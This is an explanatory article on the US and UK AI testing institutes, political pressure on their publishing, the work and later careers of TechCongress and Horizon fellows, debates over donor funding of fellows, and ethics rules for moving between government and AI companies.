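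UK AISI's leadership has also changed, though apparently more calmly. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in September 2025, according to Transformer. Earlier that year, the institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, but the Societal Impacts notice shows that it still works on broader harms such as damage to psychological wellbeing.

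### The halt in publishing

In June 2026 the administration told the US center to stop publishing its evaluations. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was among the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. A week earlier, President Trump had ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center keep publishing where possible.

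The center did not stop publishing entirely, so the Associated Press went too far in November when it said the center "has stopped publishing its research." NIST (2026) released the center's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 17 July. In early December, the center's NIST publication list also included a joint assessment with UK AISI, an entry on the later GLM-5.3, guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI improves people's work. Some findings do seem to have disappeared. Khanna cited reports that the center no longer publishes what it learns about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. An engineer who wants a public record of their work would probably do better working on evaluation methods than on tests of unreleased American models.

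### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Formally, the center still reports to the director of NIST.

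Critics fear that political appointees could now alter or bury findings that the technology industry dislikes. They have some grounds for this, because one of the two people in line to supervise the officials helped order the earlier halt in publishing. The center also has little legal protection against such pressure as long as its duties are not written into law.

Others think the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. It had little influence where it was. When the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models earlier in 2026, the center seems to have tested the technology days beforehand, but Transformer found that the results had little effect on the decision. Staff who report to the White House may at least get their results to the people making decisions.

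Both readings could be right, because advice given in private can have more influence even though the public sees less of it. UK AISI's example suggests that an institute can be close to political leaders and still have its findings made public. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have published vulnerabilities that the institute found in their models. The same documents listed none found by the US center. Before accepting a job there, an engineer could ask who approves publication and whether that person works at NIST or the White House.

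## What fellows do, where they go next, and what critics say

Congressional fellows spend much of their time reading, meeting people who want something from their office, and writing short documents for others to use. Several former fellows describe this work on TechCongress's blog. TechCongress also uses the blog to recruit applicants, so these fellows tend to recommend the job, but some are frank about what went wrong.

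### A hearing memo, step by step

Anna Nickelson, a roboticist, spent 2025 with Senator Ben Ray Luján, the senior Democrat on the Senate's telecommunications subcommittee. She writes in *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow* that whenever the senator planned to attend a hearing, the team had two to five days to write a briefing memo. They researched the subject and the witnesses, met constituents and interest groups, and looked up the senator's history on the topic, then cut this down to a few pages. They also wrote questions that the senator could ask and a witness could answer within five minutes, the time limit for each senator.

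For hearings of Luján's own subcommittee, the team also drafted an opening statement, helped the other Democratic offices prepare, and interviewed, chose and coached the Democrats' witness. One question that Nickelson helped write drew a strong reaction on Twitter.

Nickelson's technical background mattered most in conversation. She could explain why companies spend millions protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network. She could also ask lobbyists questions that showed their company wasn't really trying to solve a problem.

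How much of this a fellow does depends on the committee. Halfway through the year, Luján's team was on its twelfth markup, a session in which members amend a bill and vote on it, while another fellow's committee had yet to hold its first. Applicants who want time for longer projects could ask an office how often its committees meet.

### Bills, letters and emergencies

Fellows who hope to write laws are often disappointed. Crystal Grant, a geneticist who joined Senator Elizabeth Warren's oversight staff in 2020, worked on three bills, none of which were introduced. In *Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, Grant explains that investigating agencies looked more promising than legislating because Democrats were in the minority.

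That work usually began when Grant noticed a problem in a scientific paper or the news. For some projects, Grant then looked for other members of Congress to join, because more names bring more attention. According to Grant, a review of studies on racial bias in medical devices led the Food and Drug Administration to act, and a check of statistics from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention led that agency to correct its estimates of COVID mortality risk for people of color. The agencies may have had other reasons, but these are more concrete results than most fellows can cite.

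Fellows can also draft amendments to a bill that is likely to pass anyway. Joel Burke, who came from an AI startup and worked in both the House and the Senate, drafted amendments to the annual defense bill that became law. In *Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, he also remembers spending probably hundreds of hours in meetings that could have been emails, and many times when colleagues called an idea impossible or said someone had already tried it.

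Some fellows don't work on technology at first. David Cook, a former soldier, had offered Representative Darrell Issa's office ideas on patents and the law governing online platforms. He started on 15 August 2021, the day Kabul fell, and a colleague asked him to see what he could do about Afghanistan. Cook recalls in *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow* that the office directly helped 74 Americans leave Afghanistan. He felt guilty about neglecting technology policy until TechCongress's founder, Travis Moore, wrote to encourage fellows doing evacuation work. Cook later worked on a digital forensics investigation and the security of the electrical grid, but he remembers the Afghanistan work as the most rewarding part of his fellowship.

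Victoria Houed applied for her fellowship in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). She ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House, which she said was "not part of my plan at all".

Anna Lenhart, a 2020 fellow, had the kind of placement many engineers probably imagine. Lenhart joined the House antitrust subcommittee during its 16-month investigation of Apple, Amazon, Google and Facebook. Lenhart (2026) reports in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About* that the subcommittee collected nearly 1.3 million documents and interviewed more than 240 people. The questions at the main hearing were specific enough to catch the chief executives off guard.

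Lenhart credits the committee's professional staff. House committees employed 2,233 people in 1992 but only 1,170 in 2023. Lenhart argues that with so few specialists, many investigations now amount to a letter, a press release and a hearing staged for social media. A fellow is therefore more likely to do substantial work on a committee that still has experienced investigators, and may want to ask who they are before accepting a place.

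### What supervisors value

Moore started TechCongress because, as a House staffer, he kept running into technology questions that nobody in the building could answer. He told IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that fellows act as information "hubs" for their offices.

*TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr, 2018) evaluates the programme's first three classes, drawing on interviews with ten fellows and seven senior staffers who had supervised them (four Democrats and three Republicans). Seven of the fellows had used letters to agencies or companies, six had worked on hearings, five had used meetings in the office, and only two had worked on bills.

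Supervisors and fellows agreed that an engineer is especially useful when a lobbyist visits, because the engineer can tell whether a technical claim is true. Supervisors also wanted fellows to bring their own ideas, and one thought the best fellows push their office a little. But another supervisor said fellows often lack a political filter, meaning they can see that a policy would be better, but not whether anyone will notice or whether voters at home will understand it.

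Fellows could take on real responsibility within about two months if they watched how colleagues worked. One admitted to creating more work at first, because others had to fix what they had done. A fellow with a science background initially thought everyone was just talking, and took a while to see that the job was to compare people's views before advising a powerful person.

Some fellows were more critical. One described an office where staff competed to do something the boss could take credit for. Another, who had more policy experience than most, doubted that their success came from engineering skill and called themselves "an activist more than a technologist". A third worried about being treated as an expert on every kind of technology. These accounts matter for engineers who expect their technical knowledge to settle arguments.

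The evaluation is much weaker evidence that the programme works. Shorr did not set out to judge performance, and treated the programme's placements and the satisfaction of fellows and offices as evidence of its success. Advice on TechCongress's operations went into a separate confidential report. Everyone interviewed had taken part in the programme, so there was no comparison with offices without a fellow. The classes were also small, with two fellows in 2016 and six in 2018, and they finished years before Congress began debating systems like ChatGPT.

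### Where fellows go next

By the end of 2025, 35 of TechCongress's 130 fellows (27%) had taken full-time jobs as congressional staff. TechCongress's *From Fellows to Staffers* lists 30 from earlier years and five from the 2025 class. One of the five is Ilona Bodnar, the former Google data scientist, who stayed with the Senate Homeland Security committee as a technical policy advisor. Roll Call's higher total of 140 fellows dates from February 2026, after a new class had arrived that couldn't yet have moved into permanent jobs.

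The 27% probably counts everyone who ever took a staff job, including those who have since left. Lenhart stopped working in Congress in 2023, and Burke now works for Mozilla, the company behind the Firefox browser.

Horizon's figures are much higher, mainly because they count more destinations.

| Source and date | Share of former fellows | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| TechCongress, end of 2025 | 27% | A full-time job on congressional staff |
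| TechCongress, 2026 | About a third | A job in Congress or the executive branch |
| Horizon, July 2025 | More than 90% | A full-time job in policy or government |
| Horizon, July 2025 | 100% | A full-time policy or public service job, or graduate school |

Both Horizon figures appear in the same recruitment notice, which Rise's *2026 Horizon Fellowship* reproduces. They are compatible if the remaining few per cent went to graduate school. Founders Pledge's donor page, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, gives 100% for policy and public service roles alone. This doesn't match the notice, though it could have been true of an earlier, smaller group.

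TechCongress's results would look similar if it counted the same way. It estimates that another third of its fellows join think tanks or civil society groups and the last third return to industry in jobs that involve more policy. Two-thirds would then be in government or nonprofit policy work, and nearly all fellows would be in policy work of some kind. The estimate is rough and may be old, since the same page still refers to 95 fellows in total. For an engineer who wants a government job, the 27% is the most useful number here because it is clearly defined and based on a count.

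These figures don't measure the fellowships' effect, because the programmes choose people who already want to work in policy. TechCongress selects partly on how applicants plan to use the fellowship in their careers. Cook had been looking for a congressional internship before TechCongress called. Julie Lin, a hardware engineer at Microsoft, had begun during the pandemic to question the value of making slightly better devices, according to TechCongress' *Alumni Spotlight* (2025). Both might have found another way into policy, perhaps later or in a worse job.

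A fairer test would compare fellows' careers after a few years with those of finalists who narrowly missed a place. If half of those finalists also ended up in government, a 90% placement rate for fellows would be much less impressive. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* gives some reason for caution. It studied 27 former federal chief AI officers and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. Fellows are usually younger and less senior, so they may change direction more easily, but that also needs evidence.

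Democrats are expected to take control of the House in January 2027, which would also affect the next class's job prospects. The majority party hires most committee staff (Irwin, 2026, *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...*), so fellows in Democratic offices may find more committee jobs open to them, while those in Republican offices will probably find fewer.

### Who pays the fellows

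The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people working in Congress or federal agencies. Critics object that donors with views on AI policy, or money in AI companies, can use this to gain influence.

The dispute became prominent in October 2023, when Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Open Philanthropy is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organization is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it will do the most good and that has put great weight on the risk of an AI catastrophe. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first class.

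Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and lost privacy. Other critics worried about financial ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licenses for advanced AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Raji thought licensing would protect the companies that were already ahead.

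The commercial argument has gaps. OpenAI's chief executive supported licensing, but an Anthropic co-founder publicly opposed it. Open Philanthropy argued that the rules would burden large developers most, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Fortune (2023) went further than Politico's evidence when it called the influence covert, since Horizon listed fellows and their placements on its own website.

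Horizon replied that it doesn't pursue policy goals, choose fellows for their beliefs or direct them to particular offices. Yet in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. The document is weak evidence of screening, but it shows that the funder's concerns helped shape the original recruitment.

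Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, also said the nonprofit now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but did not answer when asked how much of its funding still came from there. Good Ventures, another organization run by Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million that same year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon still depended heavily on the couple's money, though it may well make its own decisions.

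The Examiner's article, apparently from autumn 2025, shifted the argument to export controls on advanced chips. It noted that one Horizon fellow had supported work on those controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another had researched them at the Commerce Department. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would put American buyers of top chips ahead of foreign ones. Banks's office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The case fits the worry about donors' ideas better than the one about their investments, because many effective altruists favor export controls and chipmakers stand to lose sales from them.

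Horizon answered that its fellows and donors span the political spectrum and that host offices direct the work. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows have published criticism of apocalyptic claims about AI. Senator Martin Heinrich's office told Politico that its fellow always worked under senior staff.

Supervision is a limited safeguard against slanted advice. Offices take fellows because they lack people who understand the technology, which makes it harder for them to notice when advice is slanted. Shorr's interviews also suggest that good fellows do more than follow instructions, since supervisors wanted them to propose things the office hadn't thought of.

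TechCongress fellows sign a conflict-of-interest statement and must follow House and Senate rules on gifts, solicitations and payments for speeches or articles. These rules mainly stop fellows from profiting personally, and don't clearly stop them from working on subjects on which a donor to the programme has strong views. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wants fellows kept off such subjects. David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where fellows come from. Disclosure would be easier to adopt, since Stretton's rule could bar an AI fellow from working on AI.

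The objection to Horizon also applies to AAAS's congressional AI cohort. AAAS says the cohort had substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia when it was new. Those companies have a more direct interest in AI law than Moskovitz's foundation does.

Neither Politico nor the Examiner showed that a fellow had changed a bill to suit a donor. But some offices did not respond or would not say what their fellows had worked on, so this is hard to rule out. Without fellows, Congress would probably rely more on lobbyists. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) reports that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members. It calls for Congress to rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment, its own advisory body until 1995. Zwetsloot told Politico that ideally offices would have permanent experts and no longer need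 programmes like Horizon.

There are small signs of that. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is recruiting an AI fellow directly for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Irwin found that apparently no one else on a House member's personal staff works only on AI.

### Moves between government and AI companies

Moves between AI companies and government raise the same worry, even though no donor pays the salary. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a research nonprofit before joining the US center at NIST in 2024. Collin Burns also worked at AI companies before his brief appointment there. Jason Matheny oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, then became head of the think tank RAND. In September 2023 he joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic, around the time he was recommending AI licensing to Congress. RAND said it had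 reviewed the role for conflicts and that Matheny had no financial interest.

These moves are useful because an institute that tests advanced models needs people who have built them, and a company may handle regulation better with staff who know how government works. But former officials also take contacts and inside knowledge with them. Burke describes lobbyists who used to work in Congress as some of the best sources on how legislation works, and companies hire them for that knowledge.

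Federal ethics law generally bars employees of the US center from official work that would affect their own financial interests, including shares they still own. For a year after leaving a company, they should normally also stay out of specific matters involving it unless their agency gives permission. Those matters could include testing the company's models, so an engineer from a major AI developer should ask which evaluations they could work on in the first year.

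Leaving is less restricted. Former federal employees can usually take a job at an AI company, but they may never represent it to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract or investigation, that they worked on personally and substantially. In Britain, the Business Appointment Rules can require civil servants to get permission before taking an outside job, and the government can attach conditions such as a waiting period. Someone who plans to spend two years at UK AISI and then return to industry should ask how the rules would apply to their grade before signing.
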